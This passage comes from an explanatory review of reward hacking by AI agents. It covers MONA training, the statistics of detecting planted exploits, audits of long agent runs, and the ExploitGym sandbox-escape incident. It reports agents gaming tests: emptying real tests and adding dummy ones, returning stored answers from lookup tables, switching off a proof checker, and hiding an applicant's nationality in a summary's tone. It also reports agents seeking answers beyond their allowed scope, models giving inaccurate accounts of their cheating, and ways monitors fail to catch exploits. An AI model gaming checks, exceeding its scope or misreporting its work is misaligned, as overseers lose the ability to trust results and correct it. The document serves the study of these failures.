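where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. In Camera Dropbox, the second point therefore never strengthens the push that blocked the camera, and an overseer who wants one block in the hole has no reason to approve of that push. The agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer recognises each step as useful.

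*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports that neural networks trained on the published task with ordinary reinforcement learning used the exploit in 91.5% of cases. Those trained with MONA used it in 0.0% of cases and did what the designers intended in 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with two steps each. In one, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then code that has to pass them. A judge checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that made the second step trivial. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set.

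In the other task, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The rewarded decision scores 1 point and the other scores −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model with ordinary training exceeded this by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

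An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a good strategy from its results if the overseer fails to see the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The method also does not prevent single-step exploits, such as code that lists the expected answers to the tests. Multi-step exploits can return if approval depends on results. When the overseer in the loan task judged each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary.

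*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced the perfect overseer with one learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never used the exploit, but it completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It was also trained far less than the agents in the original experiments. An agent that fails at nearly everything rarely has a chance to use an exploit, so an exploit rate of zero means little without the success rate.

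### Longer exploits in Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the exploit in Camera Dropbox in two ways. They enlarged the grid, which also lengthened the intended route, and the results stayed broadly the same. In another version, they made the boxes partly transparent, so that the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The intended task was still to push one box into the hole.

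When the exploit required more boxes, the agent could plan further ahead without learning it. An agent that counts rewards only over the next ten steps has no reason to begin a detour that pays off after fifteen. The two language-model tasks always had two steps, so they don't allow this comparison.

The camera experiment varies how far ahead an agent has to plan but not how much it has to discover, because the agent was given the rules of the grid at the start. Another experiment confirms that MONA did not avoid the exploit by failing to discover it. Farquhar and colleagues started training from a neural network that always used the exploit, and MONA still removed the behaviour in about as many steps as it needed to learn the intended task from scratch.

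The Wordle experiment has the opposite limitation, because the agent has to find the file but uses no turns doing so and benefits soon afterwards. A test of exploits with delayed benefits would combine the two designs. The agent would have to discover the exploit itself and take steps that reduce its reward along the way, and the designers would vary the number of those steps while keeping the honest task fixed.

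### How a test can miss a planted exploit

Even in such a test, an agent's clean record could have several causes. The chance that a run reveals an exploit is

chance of reaching it × chance of taking it once reached × chance of detecting it once taken

Suppose an agent reaches the exploit in 20% of runs and uses it in half of those, and the grader catches half of the uses. Each run then has a 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% chance of producing a recorded case, and 20 runs have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of producing at least one. More than a third of 20-run tests would therefore record no cases, even though the agent uses the exploit half the time it reaches it.

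Zero cases in 20 runs is also compatible with a wide range of rates. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate *r* for which (1 − *r*)²⁰ = 0.05, or about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximation of this limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% at the same confidence takes 299 clean trials. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If every run begins with the same habits and searches the same places, 20 runs provide less evidence than 20 independent runs would.

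The 14% also covers only recorded cases. If the grader misses half, the agent could be using the exploit in up to 28% of runs. The result is even weaker evidence about whether the agent would use the exploit once it found it. With the same grader, an agent that reached the exploit in 20% of runs and used it every time would have a recorded rate of 10%, which 20 clean runs do not rule out.

Running more trials is often the least efficient remedy. The table shows how many runs the agent in the example would need for a 95% chance of at least one recorded case.

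| Test | Chance per run | Runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 5% | 59 |
| The grader catches every case | 10% | 29 |
| Every run starts within reach of the exploit | 25% | 11 |
| Both changes | 50% | 5 |

Kaur makes the related point that a clean result should change an evaluator's mind more when safe and unsafe models would behave more differently in the test. If an evaluator thinks an agent is equally likely to behave as in the example or to never take the exploit, 20 clean runs lower the probability of the first possibility only from 50% to 26%. By Kaur's calculation, one clean trial of a method that brings out the behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean trials of a test where the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

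Thaman puts an upper limit of 1.3% on the exploit rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never used an exploit on the standard tasks. The same arithmetic applies to the planted tests, where Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened no hidden file in 30 runs at each level. Their true rate at any one level could still be as high as 9.5%.

The rules for detecting exploits also need checking. Thaman read 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits, but up to 5.8% of unflagged runs could still contain one. Since the rules flagged 6.5% of runs in the standard environment, the true rate there could be almost twice as high. Reading the models' written reasoning would also miss some exploits, because 28% of those Thaman found came without an explicit rationale.

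### Measuring each chance separately

Designers can estimate the three probabilities separately. They can count how often ordinary runs reach the exploit, start other runs next to the exploit to see how often agents take it, and feed known exploits to the grader to see how many it catches. Each estimate needs far fewer runs than it would take to observe all three events together.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what such piecewise tests can prove about dangerous tasks with several milestones. Suppose a task has four milestones, and an agent fails all ten attempts at each one when it starts from a prepared position. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning of the task, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has less than a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at single milestones. If the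 agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same guarantee covers only ten attempts.

An agent that keeps notes or files while working towards an exploit can often record what it learned from a failed step and try again, as GPT-6 Astra could in NetHack and as the agents in the ten-game Wordle runs did. A test that wipes the agent's memory after every attempt would underestimate how often the agent eventually reaches the exploit.

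The calculation also assumes that agents succeed at least as often from prepared positions as from positions they reach by themselves. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests do not check this. The assumption could easily fail for exploits. Suppose agents reach an exploit in 20% of runs and take it half the time when designers place them beside it. The calculation then predicts that they use it in 10% of runs. But the runs that reach it unaided may be mostly those in which the agent was already looking for a way around the task. If the agent takes the exploit in every run that reaches it, the true figure is 20%.

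Designers can test the assumption by saving the state of any run that reaches the exploit unaided, including the agent's history and notes, and restarting from that state several times. If agents take the exploit more often from these states than from prepared ones, the prepared tests underestimate the risk.

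## Shortcuts that turned up in long agent runs

Some studies audit agents' runs for exploits that nobody planted. The researchers don't know in advance what to look for, but the exploits they find are ones that agents came up with themselves. Three such studies appeared in 2026. In one, agents worked on exploits for 30 to 40 steps or more without any reward. Even these exploits took less work than doing the task properly, so they are weaker evidence about delayed payoffs than their length suggests.

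### Attempts in 1,300 programming runs

*SWE-Marathon* sets 20 large tasks, mostly in programming, such as rewriting the cluster-management system Kubernetes in another language or building a working copy of the chat service Slack. A human expert would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours per task, and agents get 2 to 10 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

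A language model then helped to audit every run by reading the trajectory, the submitted files and the grader's output, and giving the run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant the agent had taken some step towards an exploit, such as opening a solution file or drafting a way to bypass the tests. At least 0.85 meant the submitted work contained a deliberate exploit.

By this measure, agents attempted an exploit in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2%. They attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 tasks.

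| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempt | Runs with a submitted exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 57 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 55 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 17 | 11 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 52 of the 57 runs where it attempted one, while the two Claude models submitted one in 2 of 19. Inspecting only the submitted work would have missed nearly all of the Claude models' attempts. The counts don't show whether the Claude models decided against the exploit in the other 17 runs or failed to make it work.

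The harness also seems to matter. In a closer study of failed runs on ten of the tasks, exploits accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and 24% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The first figure comes from only 42 failures, but a difference this large is a reason not to treat an exploit rate as a property of the model alone.

None of the 132 submitted exploits earned any reward. Before release, the designers had other agents search the tasks for exploits, and they fixed the 12 that those agents found. If the runs were independent, 132 failures would still be compatible with exploits succeeding up to about 2% of the time. The larger uncertainty is that the audit can detect only exploits that leave a trace, so an exploit that got past both the grader and the audit would be counted as an honest success.

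### Why a 40-step exploit can be the quick route

One of the longer attempts was on the Kubernetes task, where the grader required at least 3,000 tests to pass. After about 25 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that the rewrite was not feasible and wrote a script that emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones. The grader restores the original tests before it runs them, so the agent arranged for its script to run again after the restore. The grader detected the tampering and gave the run a score of zero.

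The reward for such an exploit is delayed until the grader runs. The reward for honest work is also delayed, usually for longer. *SWE-Marathon* reports that attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

Suppose the intended solution takes 2,000 steps and an exploit takes 40, and both earn a reward of 1 at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the exploit is worth about 0.67 at the start, while the intended solution is worth about two billionths. Without discounting, both are worth 1. The less an agent values distant rewards, the more it should prefer the exploit. In Camera Dropbox the effect was reversed, because the exploit took longer than the intended solution but earned more reward.

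A 40-step exploit on such a task therefore takes persistence, since the agent has to keep to a plan and correct its mistakes without any reward along the way. It does not take patience in the sense of giving up a nearer reward for a more distant one.

An exploit can also look worthwhile when it will probably fail. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving the task honestly. An exploit that uses 45% as many tokens gives the same expected reward per token if it works 13.5% of the time. If it uses 5% as many tokens, it only has to work 1.5% of the time. This calculation overstates the pressure on the agents to use exploits, because using tokens did not reduce their reward and they did not know the time limit.

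The low ratios also describe exploits that failed. The designers tried to make obvious shortcuts take at least as much work as honest solutions, and an exploit that got past every check might have taken far more than 0.45 times the work of an honest run. The agents may have underestimated how much work a successful exploit would take. Still, every ratio in the reported range is below 1, so these runs provide no example of an agent choosing an exploit that was slower than an honest solution.

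### Visible and hidden tests

An agent can also raise its score with work that is merely incomplete. *SpecBench* measures this with 30 programming tasks, from a program that reads a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent can run a set of visible tests as often as it likes, and each of them checks one feature. A second set, which the agent never sees, checks whether the same features work together. The measure is

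gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In one task, the agent has to build a database. The visible tests check separately whether the database can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may combine all three in one query. One agent wrote separate code for each feature and passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

The gap grows with the length of the task. The worst-case gap was 21 points for tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. A line fitted to the 90th percentile rises by 27 points for every tenfold increase in code (28 in the paper's abstract), though its *R*² of 0.21 means length is only a rough guide.

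Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, so the differences between models come from the hidden ones. Stronger models still had gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though smaller ones on average. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three methods for choosing which version of the code to improve next.

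An appendix to *SpecBench* reports an earlier study by the same group, in which each agent had 100 steps to improve a piece of code. The table shows how often the visible score improved while the hidden one did not, for each of three models.

| Model | Code for graphics processors | Heuristic algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

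The models' order reverses between the two columns. The second column covers only ten problems and has wide margins of error, but the table still doesn't support a general ranking of these models. On the graphics tasks, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

*SpecBench* calls the gap a measure of reward hacking, which is too strong. Manual inspection of the programs showed that deliberate exploits were rare and that most gaps came from features that did not work together. Such failures can produce a large gap without any exploit. Suppose every feature works by itself, and any two features work together 90% of the time. A hidden test that combines two features then passes 90% of the time, but one that combines four involves six pairs and, if the pairs are independent, passes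 only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time. Longer programs have more features to combine, so the gap would grow with length even if agents were no more inclined to cheat.

Results from a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision support the same point. Nobody had developed it against these tests, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, which its original tests had never checked for.

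The compiler task also produced at least one clear exploit. Codex used an existing compiler to work out the expected outputs of the visible tests in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up each test and returned the stored answer, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent selected the table because it had the higher visible score. A harness that selects by visible score can turn an exploit that an agent tries once into the final result.

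More thorough visible tests only partly fix the problem. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points.

### Exploits that began after honest work

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied when exploits happen during a run. They collected 456 trajectories from Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, three benchmarks in which agents use a computer. Three annotators reviewed each trajectory, and 314 (69%) contained at least one exploit or attempted exploit.

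The 69% is not a base rate, because Zheng and colleagues did not choose the trajectories at random from the more than 31,000 public runs. They kept runs with complete records on fixed versions of the tasks, and the collection also includes an unreported proportion of exploits that researchers had deliberately elicited. From SkillsBench, for instance, they used 55 of 23,648 runs, and 48 of the 55 contained an exploit. If every run they left out was clean, the rate across all 31,000-plus runs would be about 1%. The 13.8% from *SWE-Marathon* is closer to a base rate because that audit covered every run, although it applies only to those tasks, models and harnesses.

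The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%, which would be steps 300 and 380 in a 500-step run. Failed attempts count towards only the first median, so the gap between the two doesn't show how long an exploit typically took. Agents often began looking for weaknesses much earlier, but they usually did legitimate work before they tried to use one.

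Individual runs in *SWE-Marathon* show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 worked on a compiler for about 513 steps before abandoning the remaining features and writing out the visible tests' expected results. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much legitimate work on a program that runs WebAssembly, a compact code format used by web browsers. At step 1,505, it decided to reject the tests' invalid examples by recognising them instead of checking whether programs were valid.

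Agents may turn to exploits late in a run because honest work has stalled, as in the Kubernetes run, or because they need that long to understand the grader. Zheng and colleagues recorded the weaknesses that agents used but did not try to infer motives. Researchers could compare the two explanations by restarting runs shortly before the first attempted exploit and helping some of the agents with the honest task. If those agents then did not exploit the grader, stalled work would be the more likely cause.

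### What the start and the final answer leave out

A monitor that reads only the first half of a run would stop before the median first attempt at a shortcut. The steps it read would mostly be listing folders, reading files and running tests, which agents that take no shortcuts also do.

A correct final answer may not show how the agent arrived at it. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which an agent must work out which billing records belong to the same customer. One agent found the correct groupings in the benchmark's public files, converted them to the required format and got full marks. Another worked them out from the records and got the same score.

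In a second task, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It switched off the final check by changing a setting in the submitted files, then submitted a proof that the check would have rejected. This also got full marks. Both tasks ran the grader in a separate environment, which protected the grader from tampering but not from misleading input.

In 110 of the 419 exploits that Zheng and colleagues identified, the agent started with one weakness and got its score through another. Most often, it first gained control of something the grader relied on and later used that control to produce a false result. The first step adds nothing to the score and may look like an ordinary edit, so someone who sees only that edit, or only the score, may not realise that the two are connected.

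Inspecting a task before any agent runs can reveal such weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues built software that found between 77% and 100% of the known exploit routes, depending on the benchmark, using only the task files. But inspection shows only that an exploit is possible. As in the billing task, one agent may use a weakness that another ignores.

Reading the whole transcript does not always settle the question either. When Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, the transcript and the result for 40 runs, it labelled only 36% of them correctly, worse than guessing. Their own system also had records of what the grader read and where the score came from. It was right in 96% of the cases it decided, and left 18 of 144 undecided. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the extra records, because the two tests used different sets of runs and the below-chance result suggests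 that the 40 transcripts were unusually misleading.

The agents' own accounts are unreliable too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested on its hacking challenges broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task in some runs, though nobody had asked the models to cheat. The models often wrote no reasoning about the step where they cheated. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, perhaps because some had misunderstood the rules. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as capability.

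These results are relevant to the last factor in the calculation for planted exploits, which is the chance of detecting an exploit once an agent uses it. That chance depends on which records the harness keeps and who reads them.

### The ExploitGym incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym tried to get the benchmark's solutions from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. ExploitGym grades agents on turning software vulnerabilities into working attacks, so reaching Hugging Face earned no credit in itself. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models spent substantial computation on preliminary steps before they could get any solution, but did not say how long the attempt lasted. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems. The unsanctioned actions that AISI found in one of its range tests occurred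 in the same month, in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

*Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, by Doan and Anderson, reports that ExploitGym's creators had expected agents to look for shortcuts and had built in a way to detect them. Jingxuan He, one of the creators, told Doan and Anderson that agents had cheated before, but only within the test environment and the files they had been given.

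Others put more weight on the conditions of the tests. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and had left out the filters that block attacks in its public products, and attacking was the assigned task. In SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, Eric Brandwine of Amazon attributes the incident more to infrastructure and controls than to models "going rogue". The software developer Simon Willison made a similar point about AISI's runs, calling the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising". The developers' filters were also off in those runs, and the agents had internet access.

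These conditions limit what the incident shows about public models in ordinary use. They explain less of the models' persistence, since removing a filter does not give a model the ability to pursue a distant and uncertain reward. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, so they had to find this exploit as well as carry it out. They were also seeking the test's answers rather than pursuing their assigned objective, unlike the agents that benefited from Zero Energy's router error.

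This makes the incident closer to a delayed-payoff exploit than most of the attempts in the three studies. But it is a single case, and OpenAI did not say how much computation an honest attempt at the same tasks would have taken. Here too, the models may have chosen the exploit because it looked like less work.
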